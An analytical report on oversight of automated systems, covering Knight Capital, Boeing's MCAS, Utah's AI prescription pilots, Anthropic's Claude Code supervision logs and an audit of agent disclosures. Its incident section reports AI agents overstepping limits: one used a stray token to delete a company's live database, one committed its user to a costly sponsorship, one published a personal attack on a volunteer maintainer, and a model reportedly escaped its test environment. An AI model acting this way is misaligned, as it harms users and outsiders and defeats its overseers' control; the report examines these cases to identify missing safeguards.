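Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

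By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. Within a year, its parent company merged with another trading firm.

### Limits checked before each order

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

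Knight's reviews mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. Reviewers didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

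The European Union's rules are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must test a trading algorithm before using or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. A self-assessment form from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists the firm's other duties, including controls on orders before they reach the market, real-time monitoring, an annual self-assessment and stress tests.

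The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. Another control limits how many times a strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system must shut itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This limit would have been the most useful control at Knight, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the fault.

Such limits stopped more than half of a mistaken order at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. UK regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. The trader also received a pop-up warning but could dismiss it without reading all of it, and it did not stop the remaining $189 billion from going to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

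### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because its engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them per flight.

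On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the plane dived into the sea. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

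US rules forbid a design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. But Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, which allowed the system to rely on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a failed sensor. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor reading also set off a stall warning and other alerts, and the crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

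MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised this to 2.5 degrees so it would work at low speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it.

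Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. Indonesian investigators found that this made it harder for the Lion Air crew to understand what was happening. After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

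The pilots were on the loop in the sense that they could see the nose drop and switch off the motor. But the Lion Air crew had to supervise MCAS without having been told it existed. The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and never so strongly that the pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

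### Software that advises and software that decides

US law treats some software that advises clinicians more lightly than software that makes decisions for them. Since 2016, it has exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. The software must be for health professionals, and they must be able to check the reasons for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.

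A program that lists the drugs recommended for a patient, with the guideline and test results behind each suggestion, can therefore qualify, but one that looks for tumours in a scan can't, even if a radiologist makes the final decision. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also said it would regulate software used for urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to check the basis for its recommendations.

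Some regulated software makes decisions itself. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild damage and 90% of those without. The developer had to measure the software's errors before release, whereas makers of exempt advisory software don't have to show the FDA any such results.

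Clinicians may not check software's advice even when they can, so asking whether they can check it is a reasonable but incomplete test. In Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment, students often followed the computer even when their gauges contradicted it. A hospital could let exempt software make the decision in practice, without any change to the product. Regulators would have to study how clinicians use such software to find out whether it still only advises.

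### Utah's prescription pilots

Software that prescribes directly to patients falls outside the exemption. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah officials waived the requirements for certain pilot programmes, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

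The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. It can't prescribe new drugs, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, in which physicians check prescriptions only afterwards, and then only a random sample.

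In October, Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, and clinicians handle anything else. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan for reducing supervision.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
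|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral |

To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases and that he hoped to offer the service to patients as young as 13. The state has approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

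Most results so far come from Doctronic, whose own physicians supplied the data. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

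Doctronic's AI would miss Nolla's 95% target on the first figure and meet it on the second, so the result depends on how the state defines agreement. A third company, Legion Health, has a stricter target for renewing psychiatric drugs, which Doctronic's AI would miss on either figure. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's system must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and then 99% over the next 1,000.

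About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also notes that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to misuse the system, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

### What a sample can detect

It is possible to work out how much a clean record in these pilots would prove. If a system makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, and the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of finding none in n cases is

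(1 − p)^n

If a system makes errors in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A first stage with no errors would therefore be weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and rarer errors are much harder to find.

| True error rate | Chance of no error in 100 cases | Chance of no error in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
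| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

500 patients are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare, serious one. This may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but it is less reassuring for psychiatric drugs. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, Legion would have a 29% chance of seeing no such case in its first 1,250 renewals.

These figures also assume that the physician notices every mistake. If the true error rate is 1% and the physician catches only 60% of mistakes, the chance of finding none in 100 reviews rises from 37% to 55%. Nolla's two physicians are less likely to miss a mistake, but both review a prescription the AI has already written, so the same plausible mistake could get past both.

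A target for agreement has a similar weakness. A system that agrees with physicians 93% of the time in the long run still has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 100 cases. The state could reduce this risk by requiring more cases, or a result well above 95% when there are only 100.

In the last stage, sampling can measure the error rate, but it protects few patients directly. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. If physicians check 100 a month, they find one mistake on average and leave about nine unchecked. Over six months they would almost certainly notice the problem, but by then the system would have issued about 60 wrong prescriptions. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the unchecked mistakes sooner, though not a drug that fails to work. Physicians could also check more of the unusual cases, such as patients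 taking several other drugs, because a random sample would include few of them.

### The same controls in each industry

Trading, aviation and medicine use some of the same controls, with very different results.

| Control | Knight's router in 2012 | MCAS before the crashes | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded actions | Price limits on some orders, but no limit on the total | 2.5 degrees at a time, but could repeat | Skin treatments for adults only |
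| Automatic limits | None that could stop the router | None if the sensor was wrong | Not publicly described in detail |
| Staged release | A few servers at a time | None | Three stages |
| Responsible firm | Knight | Boeing | Nolla |

Most of Knight's orders would have been harmless alone, and Boeing expected pilots to correct a single MCAS activation on the 737 MAX. In both cases the damage came from repetition, so limiting each action is not enough without also limiting the total. For example, a coding assistant that is allowed to delete only one file at a time can still empty a folder.

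Knight also released its code in stages, but it started five days before the exchange's new programme launched, so the early stages couldn't test how the servers would handle the programme's orders. Utah's stages are better designed because they involve real patients from the start, but they will work only if the state is willing to stop a popular service when the results are poor. The state can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot, but outsiders can't yet tell which results would lead it to do so.

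Having a responsible firm gave the authorities someone to pursue after each disaster, but it didn't prevent either one. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Responsibility is less clear in Utah. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic. The company has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company would be responsible for a mistake as a prescribing doctor normally is. Utah could settle part of this by requiring Doctronic to accept that responsibility before physicians stop approving each prescription.

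## What logs, audits and incidents show about AI assistants in use

Evidence about AI assistants in daily use is more limited than the evidence about the Knight Capital and Boeing disasters, where investigators could demand internal records. It comes mainly from usage logs that companies choose to publish, audits of what developers disclose, and accounts by people who were there when an agent did harm.

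### How long agents work alone

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the company has a lot of data on how people supervise the assistant. The most detailed analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), timed each turn from when the assistant started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

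The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models are only part of the explanation. Users may also have come to trust the product and given it more ambitious work. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled in the following weeks, and the newcomers may have given the assistant shorter jobs.

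Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes, because the five hours measure a person's working time rather than the model's. Users also have good reason to keep checking an agent that fails half of such tasks.

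Figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the assistant's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these staff work for the company that makes the assistant, and Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it with all actions approved automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

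Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt the assistant, while experienced users let it work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories don't show how often anyone stopped a harmful action. The experienced group also includes only people who kept using the product, so it may leave out people who quit after the assistant ruined their project in the first week.

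The assistant also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions could prevent many mistakes, but the logs don't record when it should have asked and didn't.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier reported an Anthropic figure of 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

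A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve commands out of habit. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the software vendor Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that the assistant proposed, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

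The other figure comes from a test with 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, while the model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is.

The test favours auto mode, a feature that Anthropic was promoting, and 116 dangerous commands still got past the reviewing model. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions using it stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. A programmer who used to see 200 requests would now see about one, and might read it properly or might have lost track of the work by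 the time it appears.

The change of default also makes future logs harder to interpret. Until August, someone who used automatic approval had usually chosen it. New users may now have it without thinking about it, so a rise in automatic approval would no longer be a sign of growing trust.

### What a company's logs leave out

Anthropic also examined a random sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

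Claude made these classifications because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves. When they checked its work on other data, it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. "Involved in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving the action. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where supervision probably matters more.

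The 0.8% looks small partly because the unit is a single tool call. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance that a job of 100 calls included at least one would be

1 − 0.992^100

or about 55%. They are certainly not spread evenly, since a typical programming job consists mostly of file edits. But an employer who wants to know how often a job ends in something permanent can't find out from a rate per call.

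Anthropic can't link the separate calls a customer's agent makes into one session. It also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether somebody reviewed the result later. Its software leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, so an unusual and dangerous use could be missing. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Supervision may work less well in law or medicine, where checking the output takes more effort.

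The largest gap in a model provider's logs is that they usually end with the assistant's action. They omit later consequences, such as a customer's lost booking or a fault that surfaces six months later. Other companies' records can fill some of this gap. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage data from Claude Code with records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. This links the agent's work to what a team produced, but the study measures productivity, not harm.

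### An audit of thirty agents

Outsiders can also examine what developers disclose about their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. It records 45 pieces of information about each agent and rates the agent's autonomy on the five-level scale based on the user's role.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level |
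|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during setup, often 3 to 5 in use |

One rating per product isn't enough for the workflow agents. An employee has plenty of control while building the agent step by step on a screen, but once it is deployed, an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody watching. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

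Developers disclosed little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it leaves out the scaffold.

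Documentation on stopping the agents was better but incomplete. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none even though they act on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. For some business products, the only choice is to stop every agent at once. Users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, can't easily step in between making a request and getting the result.

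Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behave. A developer that published no safety results may still have run tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index includes only agents with at least Level 2 autonomy and excludes those built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Readers therefore can't use it to estimate how common autonomous products are, and it has almost no information on narrow agents.

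### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

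According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a staging system, a copy that programmers use for testing, when it found that its login details didn't match. In an unrelated file, it came across a token, a kind of password for software, that gave access to PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway. It used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data.

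PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed the deletion, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane also blamed Railway, whose system erased the backups along with the volume. PocketOS eventually got the data back.

Some of the details come from the agent's written "confession". That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text and doesn't look up a record of its reasons. PocketOS and Railway could check the deletion and the token's permissions in their own records.

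### A sponsorship at Davos

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up in San Francisco, used an agent called Tasklet. One evening in January 2026, he asked it to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. The agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had found a way in, but it had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

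Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him, but he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The report says the agent went against his original instructions but doesn't quote them, so it is unclear whether he had ruled out spending money or just never mentioned it.

Withholding a credit card from the agent, as the article's headline advises, would not have helped here, because the agent made a promise in a message and the bill came later. Andrew Lee, who heads the company behind Tasklet, suggested a more useful limit: let an agent draft any number of emails, but make it check with the user before sending one.

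### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected the submission because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

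At first, nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that defines an agent's personality in a text file, which both the owner and the agent can edit. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered whether the owner might have written an instruction to retaliate or the agent might have drifted towards one.

Shambaugh later studied the AI's GitHub activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each step, but someone could still have told it once to retaliate, either at the start or just before the post.

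The owner came forward anonymously that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Yao writes that the owner reportedly gave the agent broad freedom to find bugs, reply to people and blog, and did not review the post before it appeared. Much of this comes from the owner, who has a reason to play down their part.

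The owner had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the owner's files but not the people the agent wrote about.

### The limits that were missing

Each of these agents had a legitimate task and took a harmful step that its user had not specifically requested, as far as the accounts show.

| | PocketOS | Davos | OpenClaw agent |
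|---|---|---|---|
| What the user authorised | Work on a test system | Arranging a talk or meetings | Fixing bugs, replying to people and blogging |
| What the system chose | Deleting a storage volume with a token it had found | Accepting a paid sponsorship | Publishing a personal attack |
| Missing limit | A token that worked only on test data, and separate backups | Approval before any promise to pay | Approval before posting about a named person |
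| Who could have set it | PocketOS and Railway | Heyneman and Tasklet's developer | The agent's owner and OpenClaw's developers |

In the first case, the decisive limits were outside the agent. Railway could have kept the backups where a deletion would not reach them, which would also have protected PocketOS from a careless employee. In the other two cases, the harm came from words sent to other people, so the obvious safeguard was to require approval before sending.

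Matplotlib had a rule requiring human involvement, but it could apply the rule only to code submitted to the project, not to what an agent published elsewhere.

According to Northern Insight, an OpenAI model also left its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Northern Insight mentions a similar episode at Anthropic.

### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

The number of public incidents depends on three things:

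reports = tasks × harm rate × share of harms that become public

Usually only the number of reports is known, which isn't enough to work out how often harm occurs. Suppose people publish ten reports of harm about a product that has completed 10 million tasks. If one harm in ten becomes public, there were 100 harms, or one per 100,000 tasks, but if only one in a thousand does, there were 10,000, or one per 1,000 tasks.

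A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. The number of Claude Code users doubled within about six weeks in early 2026. If each person used it as much as before, public incidents could have doubled without the product becoming more dangerous.

The share of incidents that becomes public probably varies widely. Crane and Shambaugh write well and had striking stories to tell. Reporters took an interest in Summer Yue, whose email agent started deleting messages by the thousand, because she is a researcher at Meta's AI lab. A firm that loses data because of its own agent may not want its customers to find out.

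Incident databases can also make the evidence look broader than it is. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS reproduces the Tom's Hardware article, which is based on Crane's post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, uses an AI-written summary. The entry mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post offers a "30-hour timeline" of events, which may not be the same thing. It also mentions significant data loss but not the later recovery.

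In the matplotlib case, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotes from Shambaugh that AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised, but anyone counting press reports as independent confirmation would have included it.

Incident reports are still valuable because one well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. PocketOS learned from its incident what its token could do, and other Railway customers could check their own tokens the same day.

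### Whether logs and incidents show the same weak points

Both the logs and the incidents show that people are an unreliable safeguard at the moment an agent acts. Users in the logs approve nearly everything, and no account of the incidents mentions anyone approving the harmful step. Heyneman was asleep, and the OpenClaw agent's owner hadn't read the post. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, a fifth as long as the median turn in Claude Code. Interrupting the agent, which experienced users rely on, would hardly have helped in any of these cases.

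In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to ask for missing passwords or permissions. The PocketOS agent met the same kind of obstacle but found a token and carried on. In a model provider's log, the deletion that followed might look like one more request to a cloud service. The log would not show that the token was too powerful or that the backups would disappear too, because PocketOS and Railway held that information.

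Harm to outsiders also barely shows up in the logs. Shambaugh never used the agent that attacked him, so no count of approvals or interruptions includes him. Public audits have a different gap. Most of the security problems in the Index involve browser agents following malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but as far as anyone has reported, no attacker tricked any of the three agents here.

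Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because that requirement creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that position, but its figures on fatigue support it. The incidents support a narrower rule that an agent must ask before doing something irreversible or making a commitment to someone else. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% is roughly right, irreversible actions would produce only about one request per 125 actions, few enough for a person to read each one.

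Those actions can be hard to recognise in advance. A scaffold can easily detect a command that deletes a storage volume, but the message that committed Heyneman to the sponsorship was one of many in a long conversation. To be sure of catching it, Tasklet would have had to hold every message until he woke up.

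## Court decisions on who answers for the harm

When a partly automated system causes harm, the company behind it can argue that the user was responsible or that the system acted on its own. Courts have heard versions of both defences, but few of these cases have reached a final judgment. A judge who lets a claim go ahead has decided only that it might succeed.

| Case | System | Furthest point reached |
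|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Driver assistance in a car | Jury verdict in 2025, under appeal |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Airline's customer service chatbot | Final decision of a small-claims tribunal in 2024 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT, which a lawyer used for research | Penalty for the lawyers in 2023 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Software that screens job applicants | Early rulings in 2024 and 2025 |
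| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbot app with fictional characters | Early ruling in 2025, then an agreement to settle |

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control but left some other Autopilot features running.

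McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing near it, killing her and seriously injuring him.

McGee and the car shared control, but the two sides still disagree about how. He had a foot on the accelerator, and the car detected his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn him or brake. The parties disputed whether automatic braking was still active.

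In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for ignoring its warnings. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

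### Why the driver's fault did not end the case

McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who also sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom threw out their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). She let a jury hear the claims that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the second, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the failure to use that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

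The victims' lawyers pointed to three weaknesses. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The car measured attention by the force of a driver's hands on the wheel, so it could not detect that McGee was looking at the floor. It also failed to brake for an obstacle it had detected.

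Tesla replied that a driver decides when to use a Level 2 system and remains responsible throughout. McGee had admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to stop at signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially, so a driver's admission of fault did not make him the only cause. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that Tesla could have foreseen this. The jury could still find for Tesla after that early ruling.

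### From 33% to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found both McGee and Tesla responsible. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, gives the split as 67% for McGee and 33% for Tesla. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owes its percentage of each:

0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million

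0.33 × $70 million = $23.10 million

The two sums make $42.57 million in compensatory damages. Each percentage point of fault was therefore worth $1.29 million.

The jury also assessed $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, and to award them, jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. That standard is much harder to meet than the one for a design defect.

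Hanson Bridgett compares the punitive award with Tesla's estimated value of about a trillion dollars and doubts that the award was irrational. Its note puts the award at 0.0002% of that value, but the correct figure is 0.02%. That is still a small share, but a company's ability to pay is not evidence that it deserved the punishment.

### The fight over the verdict

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), and its website lists the case as pending.

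The most important dispute is over causation. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash, because no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The victims' own experts accepted that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and one of them conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

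The victims' lawyers had answered before trial that Tesla's design made such carelessness more likely. One of their experts, Alan Moore, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. He also thought that if the car had warned the driver or braked when it first detected the obstacles, it would have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

The record of strikeouts is their strongest evidence. Every carmaker knows that some drivers look at their phones, but Tesla had data showing that McGee kept ignoring the system's warnings, and he could undo its lockout in a few seconds. A longer lockout still might not have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have been just as careless driving without the system.

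The second dispute is about which safeguards a reasonably designed car needed in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the technology that existed when the product was made. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the missing safeguards were not standard then, and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature without several more will discourage it from adding any. It also warns that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane might brake for harmless ones and be hit from behind.

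This argument is much stronger for braking than for limiting where Autopilot works. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, and its manual already told drivers to use it only there. Another of the victims' experts, Mary Cummings, said that General Motors and Ford restricted their systems this way. Tesla replied that only General Motors could do so in 2019, and that its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

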